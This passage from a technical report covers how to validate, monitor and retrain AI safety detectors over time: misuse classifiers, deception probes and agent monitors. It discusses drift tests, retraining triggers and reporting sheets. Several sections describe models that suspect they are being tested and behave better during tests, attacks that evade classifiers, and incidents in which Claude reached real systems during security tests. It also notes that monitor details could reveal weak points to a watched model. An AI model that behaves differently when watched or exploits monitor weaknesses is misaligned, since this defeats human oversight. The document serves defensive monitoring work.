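| Of these, cases in which it suspected a test | 2 | 10 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate if the monitor catches every case | 4% | 21% |

The new model looks five times better behaved, although it behaves the same as before when it doesn't suspect a test. The company also knows much less about how well its monitor works, because 13 cases cannot rule out a miss rate of 21%. Most of those cases come from runs in which the model suspected a test, so they may not resemble misconduct in real use.

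Safer models also produce few unsafe replies to test on, even when nothing suggests that they detect the test. Bakker and Louizos found that only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' replies to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe. At those rates, a test set of 200 replies would contain about 2 to 10 unsafe ones. The results for those models also varied widely between training runs.

A probe may also learn to detect tests. If every lie in the training data comes from a contrived scenario and every honest statement comes from ordinary traffic, a probe that detects contrived scenarios will score well. Some malware classifiers learned to recognise app stores in the same way. The honest examples should therefore come from the same scenarios as the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with their two models, which gave the same denial when it was false for only one of them.

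Developers can make scenarios more convincing by building them from real traffic, and can screen them with the questions that Smith and colleagues used. They should also report recall separately for runs in which the model said it suspected a test. A model may suspect a test without saying so, especially if it writes down less of its reasoning.

### A procedure for each update

The studies support testing the detector before an updated model goes into use, in roughly this order:

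1. Record what changed: the weights, the level of quantization, the system prompt or the tools available to the agent. Keep the old model available for comparison.
2. Run the same harmless prompts or tasks through both models, and apply the frozen detector at its frozen threshold. This gives the new false positive rate without any examples of misconduct.
3. Run the misconduct scenarios on the new model, with honest controls from the same scenarios. Label the new answers without reference to the detector's scores.
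4. Measure recall at the frozen threshold, then at a threshold that restores the old false positive rate.
5. For a monitor that reads reasoning, repeat the test with the reasoning removed.
6. Count the runs in which the model voices suspicion of a test, and report them separately.
7. If recall is too low, try the cheapest remedy first. Reset the threshold, then realign the probe, then retrain it. Test the result on cases that played no part in the repair.
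8. Until the detector passes, keep the old model in use or rely on a detector that has passed on the new one.

If the model has only been quantized, running steps 1 to 4 on a small sample will usually be enough. Fine-tuning the model or switching to a new one requires the whole procedure.

The results fit in a table with a row for each monitor version and a column for each model version. In this invented example, each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, both at that monitor version's frozen threshold.

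| Monitor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, built on model 1 | 90%, 1% | 88%, 4% | 58%, 1% |
| B, built on model 2 | Not tested | 89%, 1% | 70%, 1% |
| C, built on model 3 | Not tested | Not tested | 78%, 1% |

Judged by recall alone, monitor A still seems to work on model 2, but it raises four times as many false alarms. On model 3, its recall is 32 points lower than on model 1. Monitor C recovers 20 of those points, so that part of the drop came from using an outdated monitor. The other 12 points are lost even with a monitor built for model 3, so the new model's misconduct may be harder to detect, or the new test cases may be harder.

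Distinguishing 90% recall from 78% takes about 140 independent cases of misconduct on each model. Comparing monitors A and C on model 3 usually takes fewer cases, because both can score the same runs. If the company still offers the older models, it needs to test monitor C on models 1 and 2 before replacing monitor A everywhere.

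## Monitoring after release and deciding when to retrain

After release, an operator needs to know whether the inputs or scores have changed and whether accuracy has fallen. Software can check for changes in inputs and scores within minutes and without labels. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which may arrive weeks later. Monitoring scores alone can cause false alarms and miss real drops in accuracy.

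Xin and colleagues tracked seven measures when they tested their toxic-comment classifier on comments from 2017. Four needed no labels: the change in wording, the classifier's average uncertainty, its average score and the share of comments it flagged. All four stayed below their alarm levels, so an operator without labels would have had no warning. The other three, which relied on human annotations, all exceeded theirs. One of these was the share of comments that were toxic but that the classifier missed.

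Rare attacks are even harder to notice by monitoring the distribution of scores. If only a share π of the traffic changes, the proportion of scores below any given level can move by at most π. Suppose 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, and attackers find a disguise that lowers the scores of all these exchanges from 0.99 to 0.01. That proportion would then move by at most 0.001 percentage points, which is too little for any practical test to detect.

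Unlabelled tests are still worth running because they are fast and take little work. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals plot the results of such tests on control charts, which show the normal range and raise an alarm when a measure leaves it. Staff should then find the cause before they correct anything. For a detector, the cause might be a new group of users, a changed chat template or a fault in the logging.

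### A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. To use it as a monitor:

1. Save a set of scores from normal traffic as the reference.
2. Keep a window of the most recent scores, such as the last 100.
3. At every score level, find the share of each set that lies at or below it.
4. Take the largest gap between the two shares. This is the KS statistic.
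5. When a new prompt arrives, add its score to the window, drop the oldest score and repeat the calculation.
6. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

The table gives an invented example. A real test checks every level, but here the largest gap is at 0.05.

| Score level | Reference at or below it | Latest 100 at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 41% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
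| 0.20 | 95% | 86% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |

The KS statistic is 0.22. If the classifier flags scores above 0.5, its flag rate is still 1%, so the test detects a change that the flag rate does not show.

For a single comparison between two sets of 100 scores, the usual 5% significance threshold is about 0.19. A monitor repeats the comparison with every prompt, so it has many chances to exceed that threshold by luck. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong instead ran the monitor over 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

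A larger reference can also help the monitor detect shifts. In one of Leong's experiments, increasing the reference from 100 scores to 500 lowered the threshold from 0.292 to 0.187. The number of streams in which the monitor detected a shift affecting 30% of prompts rose from four of ten to all ten.

### How the test performed on safety classifiers

Leong tested the KS monitor on four misuse classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two small ones. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore), requests placed inside long texts, published jailbreaks, and requests with computer-generated suffixes.

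The monitor passed in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. To pass, it had to raise its alarm after the switch and raise no alarm on a matching stream with no switch. All 106 failures were false alarms, either before the switch or on the matching stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came after 40 shifted prompts on average. The delay varied by classifier and shift, from about 24 prompts for published jailbreaks on one of the small classifiers to 94 for Singlish on Llama Guard.

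These results measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores, and Leong says they do not measure loss of accuracy. The streams switched from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. The monitor also raised alarms in the long-text condition, where the software cut each prompt to 1,000 characters and left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts.

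Real traffic rarely changes so abruptly. In a simulation with one of the small classifiers, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the KS monitor detected them 80% of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit, reached the same detection rate when shifted prompts made up only 4% of the stream, but it needed about 930 prompts. Even 4% is thousands of times the share of attacks in the example above.

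Variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. Leong scored 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, with the same small classifier. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this mixture, and resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. With CUSUM, one run on the mixture produced false alarms in every stream, while another barely raised the false alarm rate. Leong did not resolve this conflict. Operators should set the threshold using traffic from their own product, including traffic from its least typical users.

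### WATCH: betting against "nothing has changed"

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses betting to handle the problem of repeated testing. For each new labelled case, it calculates how badly the model's prediction fits the label, then ranks that error among the errors on a set of earlier cases. The rank gives a p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.

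The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the p-values will be unusually low or unusually high. One of its bets on low values multiplies the money by

1 − (p − 0.5).

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long the monitor runs. If the model starts to make large errors and every p-value is 0.1, the money passes 100 units after 14 cases.

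Earlier betting tests raised an alarm at any change, including harmless ones. WATCH adds a second test that checks only the inputs. When that test detects a change, WATCH gives more weight in the main test to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. The results of the two tests together also suggest what caused a change.

| Input test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | The inputs have changed, but the model copes |
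| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs are too unlike the earlier cases for reweighting to help |
| Quiet | Alarm | The relation between inputs and labels has changed |

With false alarms limited to 1%, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm on three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed. An established method that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803. The older betting test was about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

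The main test needs a label for every case it uses, so monitoring recall requires a continuing supply of labelled attacks. At 100 attacks a month, collecting 116 to 190 cases would take between five weeks and two months. The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent, so a burst of copies from one attack campaign could set off an alarm by itself.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by using model predictions in place of most of them and correcting the resulting bias with a small labeled set. It notes that methods without true labels can limit false alarms only by assuming that the model is calibrated. That assumption is often doubtful after drift.

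### Choosing a response

When a labelled check confirms a problem, the operator has four main options. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | Sign that calls for it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The false positive rate has changed, but recall at a fixed false positive rate has not | Recent harmless traffic |
| Recalibrate the scores | The ranking of cases is as good as before, but the share that are harmful at a given score has changed | Labelled cases across the range of scores |
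| Retrain | Recall at a fixed false positive rate has fallen, and a trial detector trained on newer data does better | New labelled attacks and a new test |
| Replace | The trial detector does no better | A different kind of detector, or one that reads different inputs |

Recalibration is useful only if someone reads the scores as probabilities. As an example of replacement, a company that finds its prompt classifier cannot catch requests written in code words might replace it with one that classifies the prompt and the reply together.

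A response that takes more work can also make a model worse. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) predicted deaths within a year of a lung transplant. They built a model on patients from 2007 to 2009, used several methods to update it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

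| Quarterly update | AUC | Brier score | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Adjust the average risk | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Refit on the last quarter | 0.570 | 0.118 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the last eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Adjusting the average risk required estimating only one number, while refitting the model required estimating 15, and about 60 deaths a quarter were too few for that. With eight quarters of data, refitting worked about as well as the simple adjustment. A company that confirms a few dozen attacks a month also risks having too few cases if it retrains only on the newest ones.

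Drift alone does not justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a house-price model after prices have changed for studio flats but not for mansions. Retraining will help users little if they mostly ask about mansions. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds that the decision depends on future performance as well as present errors. If retraining would prevent five missed attacks a month, and the old detector would otherwise stay in use for three months, the company can weigh 15 prevented misses against the cost of labels, training and testing.

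### Setting trigger levels in advance

An operator who sets the retraining trigger after seeing a bad month can always explain that month away. Setting it in advance means deciding how large a drop in performance matters and how often false alarms are tolerable.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks at release, and the company plants 300 new, independent attacks every month. The company then expects about 15 misses a month. With a trigger of 24 misses, false alarms will occur in about 1.7% of months, or once in five years. If the true miss rate rises to 10%, the trigger has about a 90% chance of going off in any one month. A trigger of 18 would detect smaller increases in the miss rate, but would also go off by chance in about a quarter of months.

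Published triggers do not always allow for chance. Xin and colleagues set theirs at a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier. With 6,500 test comments, a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, even if the earlier share were known exactly. Leong's thresholds depended on the two or three highest values among 50 streams, which may partly explain why false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the four classifiers.

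Tying each trigger to an action also helps. A KS alarm should lead to a check on labelled cases, and only a failed check should lead to retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its system requests a few labels from recent cases, calculates an upper limit on the current error rate, and uses that limit to choose a response. It did better than scheduled retraining in tests on two image datasets and one artificial data stream.

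*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested a complete maintenance loop on Llama Guard 3. Sandoval and Topcu added small probes that read the classifier's activations and reverse verdicts that are probably wrong under the operator's policy. After an alarm, they labelled 300 cases and refitted the probes without changing the classifier. They accepted a repair if, on 300 other labelled cases, recall was at most 5 points below its old level and the false positive rate was at most 5 points above its old level. If the repair failed, they could add labels and try again, up to four attempts in all.

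The experiment introduced ten categories of harmful content, ten times each. The loop produced an acceptable repair in 79 of the 100 cases and used a median of 600 labels across all 100. The other 21 cases would have required fine-tuning the classifier.

The acceptance test was imprecise, however, because the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. With a standard error of 5 points, a repair that left recall 8 points too low would pass about a quarter of the time. Only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs improved recall over the old probes. In a separate test of the alarm, the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when the alarm first went off, so this loop would not respond to rare attacks either.

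Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of successive attacks, adding each repaired attack to the reference for normal traffic. Two of the sequences ended with an attack that caused no alarm. Since only alarms led to labelling, nobody could tell whether those attacks were doing harm. An operator can avoid this problem by labelling a small sample on a fixed schedule, regardless of alarms.

### Validating the updating procedure

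Frequent retraining leaves too little later data for temporal validation of each version of a detector. If a company retrains its detector every Monday, each version is in use for only a week. At 100 attacks a month, about 23 occur in that week. If the detector catches 22 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 79% to 99%. The labels may also arrive after the company has replaced that version.

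Clinical researchers have the same problem with "dynamic" models, which change as new patients arrive. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if a model is updated after every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. They propose validating the system that produces the versions, by scoring each prediction against the patient's outcome before that outcome is used in the next update.

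For a detector, the company can apply its updating rules to past data in a rolling-origin evaluation, then add live results as they arrive. Over a year, the weekly tests would cover about 1,200 attacks, enough to estimate a recall of 95% to within about 1.2 points if the attacks are independent. This estimate applies to the whole updating procedure, so the company must fully specify how it selects examples, corrects labels, sets the threshold and decides whether to accept a new version. If staff step in whenever a version looks poor, their decisions are part of the procedure too. If the company changes the rules, it must repeat the evaluation.

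Each update should use only the labels that existed at the time, as in any rolling-origin evaluation. But Schnellinger and colleagues used outcomes in each quarterly update that a hospital would not have known for another year. Their comparison shows how much data each method needs, but it probably overstates how well the updated models would have kept up with change.

A replay also cannot show how attackers would have reacted to the replayed versions, whereas the live record includes their reactions to the version in use. Retraining that works under one set of conditions may not work under another. Piet and colleagues found that self-labelled retraining worked well after a month of labelled data but poorly after a week.

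A company that retrains its detector can still track how a single version performs over time by running a frozen copy in the background, where it scores traffic but blocks nothing. Comparing the copy with the live detector on the same labelled cases after six months shows how much retraining has helped.

### What each new version still needs

A good average can hide a bad version. If recall is 95% in 51 weeks of the year and zero in the other, the average over equal weeks is still 93%. Each version therefore needs its own release test, designed to catch large failures:

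- **Recent harmless traffic.** The company can measure the false positive rate precisely, because these cases are plentiful.
- **Old attacks, sorted by family and kept out of training.** These show whether the new version has forgotten something.
- **The newest labelled attacks, also kept out of training.** There will be few of them, so the old and new versions should score the same ones.
- **A way back.** The previous version should be ready to return to use.

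Harmless traffic matters even when an update is meant to catch more attacks. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier, its recall rose by an average of 6.3 points over five training runs, but in four of those runs it blocked too many harmless cases to meet their standard. Refitting the probes afterwards brought all five runs within that standard.

### Updating less often, or updating less of the model

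Jenkins and colleagues describe several kinds of dynamic model. The simplest includes the calendar date as a predictor. Others combine each new patient's data with earlier estimates and gradually give old data less weight. With these models, two patients with identical records can receive different predictions in different months. This is a drawback for a hospital comparing its results over time or a company comparing monthly flag rates. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that guidance on such updating is scarce and that frequent updates can introduce new biases.

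Temporal recalibration changes much less of a model than retraining does. *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions* (Booth, Riley and colleagues, 2020) estimated how age, tumour stage and other predictors affect survival from colon cancer, using 48,861 patients diagnosed between 1996 and 2005. It then kept those effects fixed and re-estimated only the baseline risk, using data from 2004 and 2005. For patients diagnosed in 2006, the original model overestimated ten-year risk by 16.9% and the recalibrated model by 9.4%. The c-index, a version of the c-statistic for survival data, stayed at 0.788 because recalibration did not change the ranking of patients.

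A model built only on the recent period was about equally well calibrated, but the standard errors of its predictor effects were about twice as large. Temporal recalibration also produces a fixed model, which researchers can test on later data in the usual way. For a detector, the equivalent would be to keep the weights and re-estimate the baseline probability of harm from recent labelled traffic. This can correct for a change in how common attacks are, but it assumes that the same signs still indicate an attack as strongly as before, and attackers try to change that.

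### How blocking changes the record

Once a detector starts blocking attacks, the traffic no longer represents what attackers would try without it. In an invented example, a detector that does not change catches every attack that uses an old method and 30% of those that use a new one. After three months, most users of the old method have given up or lost their accounts.

| | First month | Fourth month |
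|---|---|---|
| Attacks using the old method | 90 | 10 |
| Attacks using the new method | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks blocked | 93 | 13 |
| Attacks that get through | 7 | 7 |
| Recall | 93% | 65% |

Overall recall has fallen by 28 points, although the detector is as good as before and the same number of attacks get through. This fall would set off a retraining trigger based on overall recall. Recall for each attack method, together with the number of attacks that get through, would show that the detector has not deteriorated. Medical models cause a similar confusion when acting on their predictions prevents the predicted outcomes.

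Retraining on this record can then weaken detection of older attacks. If the company trains only on the last three months, examples of the old method gradually disappear from the training data, and a later version may stop recognising it. Keeping old attacks in the training set prevents this, and results on the held-out archive in the release test show whether it has worked.

If a company treats unflagged traffic as harmless when it retrains, each missed attack becomes an example of acceptable use, and the next version learns to let similar attacks pass. When attacks are rare, reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic will seldom find the missed ones. Before each update, the company can also search its unflagged traffic for copies of newly discovered attacks and correct their labels.

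Blocking also leaves an incomplete record. If a classifier stops a reply midway, nobody sees how harmful the full reply would have been, and if a monitor blocks an agent's command, the agent may do something else. The company should save the blocked prompt, partial reply or command with the detector's score, so that reviewers can label it like any other case. Otherwise, the company would train the next version mainly on cases that the current detector allowed.

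## Reporting the result

A recall of 90% on later data means little unless the reader also knows the dates, the sample size, the false positive rate and the versions of the detector and the watched model. Medical researchers have two standard guides to such details. TRIPOD+AI lists what to report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI gives questions for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. Neither requires a test on later data.

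### TRIPOD+AI

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 reporting items for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. The table shows the items about time, each with an equivalent for detectors.

| Item | What researchers should report | Equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | The sources of the development and evaluation data, and how representative they are | The products that supplied the prompts or agent runs |
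| 5b | The start and end dates of data collection, and the end of follow-up | The cut-off date, the test dates and the date of the labels |
| 10 | The reason for the sample size, separately for development and evaluation | The numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and why they are enough |
| 12e | Every performance measure used | Recall and the false positive rate at the live threshold |
| 12f, 24 | Any updating that followed the evaluation, and its results | A reset threshold or a retrained version, with its new error rates |
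| 16 | Differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | A new product, usage policy or watched model |
| 20b | Key dates and numbers of events for each data source | Counts of attacks for each period and product |
| 20c | How the distribution of important variables compares with the development data | The mix of attack families and prompt lengths |
| 23a | Performance estimates with confidence intervals | The same |

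A study can satisfy every row without testing on later data. A developer who pools five years of prompts and splits them at random can give the same dates for both halves under item 5b and report no differences under item 16. Item 16 does not mention the period, so readers have to work out the time order from the dates. No item covers when the developer last corrected a label, although a correction can move a detector's cut-off date past the end of its training data.

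Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". It is unsurprising that it doesn't require a split by time, since Collins is also first author of the article that advises against such splits during development.

### PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. An assessor answers each on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rates the quality of the development and the risk that the reported performance is systematically wrong.

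Questions 1.1 to 1.3 cover whether the data sources and study design were appropriate and whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset. In the evaluation part, question 4.5 requires evidence that researchers who split a dataset avoided leakage between the parts. The jailbreak test by Zahran and colleagues would have difficulty meeting this requirement because some of its test jailbreaks disguised requests that were also in the training data.

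Question 2.4 is whether each predictor was available when the model was meant to be used. An agent monitor designed to stop a dangerous command would fail this question if its test transcripts included what happened after the command ran.

None of the 34 questions is about testing on later data, and a study can get the best rating without it. Moons and colleagues explain that an assessor might first rate the analysis as high risk because nobody tested the model on outside data. The assessor may then change the overall rating to low risk if the researchers developed the model on a large dataset and validated it internally, as long as the other three areas raise no concern. A misuse classifier tested on a random split of a large collection of prompts could be rated low risk this way.

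The age of the data can still count against a study in a separate rating for applicability, which covers whether the data match the assessor's intended use. For example, a buyer who wants to protect a product in 2026 could reasonably record high concern about a test on prompts from 2023.

### How well clinical studies comply

Temporal validation is rare in some medical fields. *Quality and transparency of reporting derivation and validation prognostic studies* (Abdulaziz, Perry and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 articles on models that predict a stroke within 90 days of a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a temporary loss of blood supply to the brain). Of the 96 external validations in these articles, the reviewers classed 4 as temporal, 64 as geographical, 26 as a change of method or setting, and 2 as unclear.

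Some of the other 92 may also have used later data. Each validation received only one label, so a test on later patients at a different hospital could count as geographical rather than temporal.

Temporal tests are much more common in some other fields. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer models, found that 46 of 56 studies tested a model on patients from a different period, and 29 of those 46 also used patients from a different location. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, on diabetes in pregnancy, found temporal tests for 9 of 12 externally validated models. But *Models for predicting short- to long-term mortality in older adults*, on hip fractures, found them for only 3 of 16.

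A high share of temporal tests can also reflect a lack of other tests. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* covers 40 studies of models for patients with a tear in the aorta. Only seven included external validation, and five of those used more recent patients from the same institution. The reviewers judged all seven analyses to be at high risk of bias, mainly because they had too few patients or outcome events.

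Reviewers have also counted how often researchers report the details. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) checked 22 machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI. The table shows their counts beside those from the stroke review.

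| What the studies reported | Stroke | Machine learning, 2018–2019 | Machine learning, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of data collection | 95 of 100 | 56 of 152 | 3 of 22 |
| Differences between development and test data | 17 of 96 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 22 |
| Reason for the sample size | 49 of 100 | 27 of 152 | 0 of 22 |
| Calibration | 5 of 100 | 19 of 152 | – |
| Complete performance results | – | 9 of 152 | 0 of 22 |

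Some of the variation comes from the scoring. Andaur Navarro and colleagues counted dates as complete only if a study also gave the length of follow-up, while Abdulaziz and colleagues required only the start and end of data collection. Partheniadis and colleagues reported that 3 studies met item 5b but 14 met item 20b, which also covers key dates, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. For item 23a, they looked for evidence of how stable performance was, which is more than the checklist's wording requires.

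All 22 COVID-19 studies came out before TRIPOD+AI, so their scores cannot show whether the checklist improves reporting. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* reviews 28 studies on muscle loss, including some from 2025. None met every applicable item, although the best met 42 of 50. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, only 4 of 28 studies met the checklist's requirements on updating.

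### What AI developers publish about their detectors

AI companies describe their detectors in research papers, blog posts and system cards, which are the reports they publish with new models. They have already disclosed most of the details a reader needs, but those details are spread across different detectors.

| Detail | A published example |
|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Sangfor gives its classifier's release date, 30 March 2026, which sets an upper limit |
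| Test dates | Sangfor followed that version's failures from April to June 2026 |
| False positive rate | Google DeepMind gives separate rates for four kinds of harmless prompt, from 0.7% to 11.5% |
| Sample size | Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor on 10,000 harmless commands and 52 dangerous ones |
| Interval | Anthropic's counts let a reader calculate one, about 9% to 30% for the monitor's miss rate |
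| Model version | Anthropic names Claude Fable 5 as the model behind its self-assessment figures |

The last example comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after replying. On Fable 5, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The summary with these figures gives no cut-off date, test dates, sample size or interval.

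The 78% measures agreement with another detector, not recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 624 of those 800. Its recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 200 it catches. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so it probably catches some of those 200. Since the monitored model is also the detector, each new Claude model needs its own figures.

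Readers can easily mistake a result for one attack method for a general one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Developers already knew of that technique, so the figure doesn't measure recall on later attacks. Even for the known technique, supporting the claim would take about 300 independent attempts without a miss.

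Comparing versions is also difficult because a company can change a classifier after releasing the model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The first comparison may not hold for later versions of Fable 5's safeguards.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested how often Fable 5 refused harmless academic questions. It records the model tested, the control model, and the version of the software that sent the questions. It also warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same. Outsiders may not notice such a change. If Anthropic published a version number for the classifier, readers could tell whether the measured rates still applied.

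Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a dated changelog, which is one way to keep such a record. In an entry dated two days after publication, Anthropic noted that the card had described the initial version of a set of safeguards. The company had released two newer versions of Fable by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Figures reported without a version therefore soon become hard to interpret.

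Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also gives counts for a search of the company's own agent transcripts. It concerns cases in which Claude gained access to real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led the company to three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

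These counts show how widely the company searched, but they provide little information about recall. Even if the four incidents were independent, finding four out of four would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. They were probably not independent, because all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

### A reporting sheet

The sheet below covers a misuse classifier at an invented company. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the closest TRIPOD+AI item.

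| Field | Entry | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Flags requests for help with cyberattacks in a chat product and a coding product | 3b |
| Detector | Classifier 4.1, built on a language model released in September 2025 | 22 |
| Threshold | Set on May traffic to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts | 15 |
| Watched model | Model B, unchanged from 2 June to 31 August 2026 | None |
| Cut-off date | 31 May 2026 | 5b |
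| Test period | 15 June to 31 August 2026, after a 14-day gap; labels as of 30 September | 5b |
| Differences from development data | New watched model; coding product added on 1 August; same usage policy | 16 |
| Harmless cases | 100,000 random prompts, one per account | 10, 21 |
| False positive rate | 130 false alarms, or 0.13% (0.11% to 0.15%); 0.11% in June, 0.11% in July, 0.16% in August | 23a |
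| Recall on new attacks | 42 of 60, or 70% (57% to 80%); one attack from each template, all first seen after 14 June | 23a |
| Recall on old attacks | 162 of 180, or 90% (85% to 94%); one attack from each template, all kept out of training | 23a |
| Labels | Two reviewers who did not see the scores; they disagreed on 3 new attacks, and without these recall would be 68% to 74% | 8a–8c |
| Separation | Grade 2 for harmless traffic; grade 4 for new attacks, because the company wrote its test plan on 20 August | 18c |
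| Updates since the test | None; next test in November or when the watched model changes | 12f, 24 |
| Withheld | The threshold's numerical value and the attack templates | 22 |

The sheet gives no overall recall. Combining the two groups would give 85%, but that figure would depend on how many old and new attacks the company chose to test.

In samples of 40,000 prompts per month, false positives rose from 44 in July to 64 in August. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. The coding product joined in August, so the company should calculate that product's false positive rate separately before it attributes the increase to drift.

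Sixty new attacks are enough to show that the classifier handles them worse than old ones, but too few to track a gradual decline. If the next test also has 60 attacks, the company could reliably detect a fall in recall from 70% only if recall dropped to about 46% or lower.

For a deception probe or an agent monitor, the sheet should also state the unit used to calculate each rate, such as a turn or a whole run. It should separately report results for runs in which the monitored model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

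### Whether the details help attackers

Some of these details could help an attacker. The sheet shows that attacks newer than the cut-off date get through three times as often as old ones. Results for each attack family, such as those Google DeepMind published for its Gemini probe, would help an attacker more. The threshold's exact value would help anyone who had a copy of the detector and could test prompts in private.

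Most of the sheet, including sample sizes, intervals, test dates and false positive rates, would not help an attacker choose a prompt. When a classifier blocks replies openly, attackers can find its weaknesses by trial and error without the sheet. If 30% of new attacks get through and attempts are independent, an attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a detector silently flags conversations for later review, because attackers get no feedback. It is also stronger for agent monitors, because a detailed report could expose a monitor's weak points to the watched model if it entered that model's training data.

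Where the law does not settle what to disclose, a company can publish the dates, versions, sample sizes and overall error rates. It can share the threshold, the templates and the results for each attack family with outside evaluators in confidence, then publish those results after fixing the weaknesses. Marking what has been left out lets readers distinguish a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

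Confidential sharing can also improve the results. While assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first scan had missed.

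## Rules that require revalidation, in medicine and in AI

Medical device law regulates changes to a model more tightly than the decay of an unchanged one. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs permission before it sells a significantly altered device, but no general rule sets a deadline for retesting an unaltered one on recent patients. European law requires continuous surveillance but leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer. AI companies have fewer duties, both when they change a model and when they leave it unchanged, and none of the main laws or codes prescribes testing a misuse classifier on later data.

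### Permission to change a medical model

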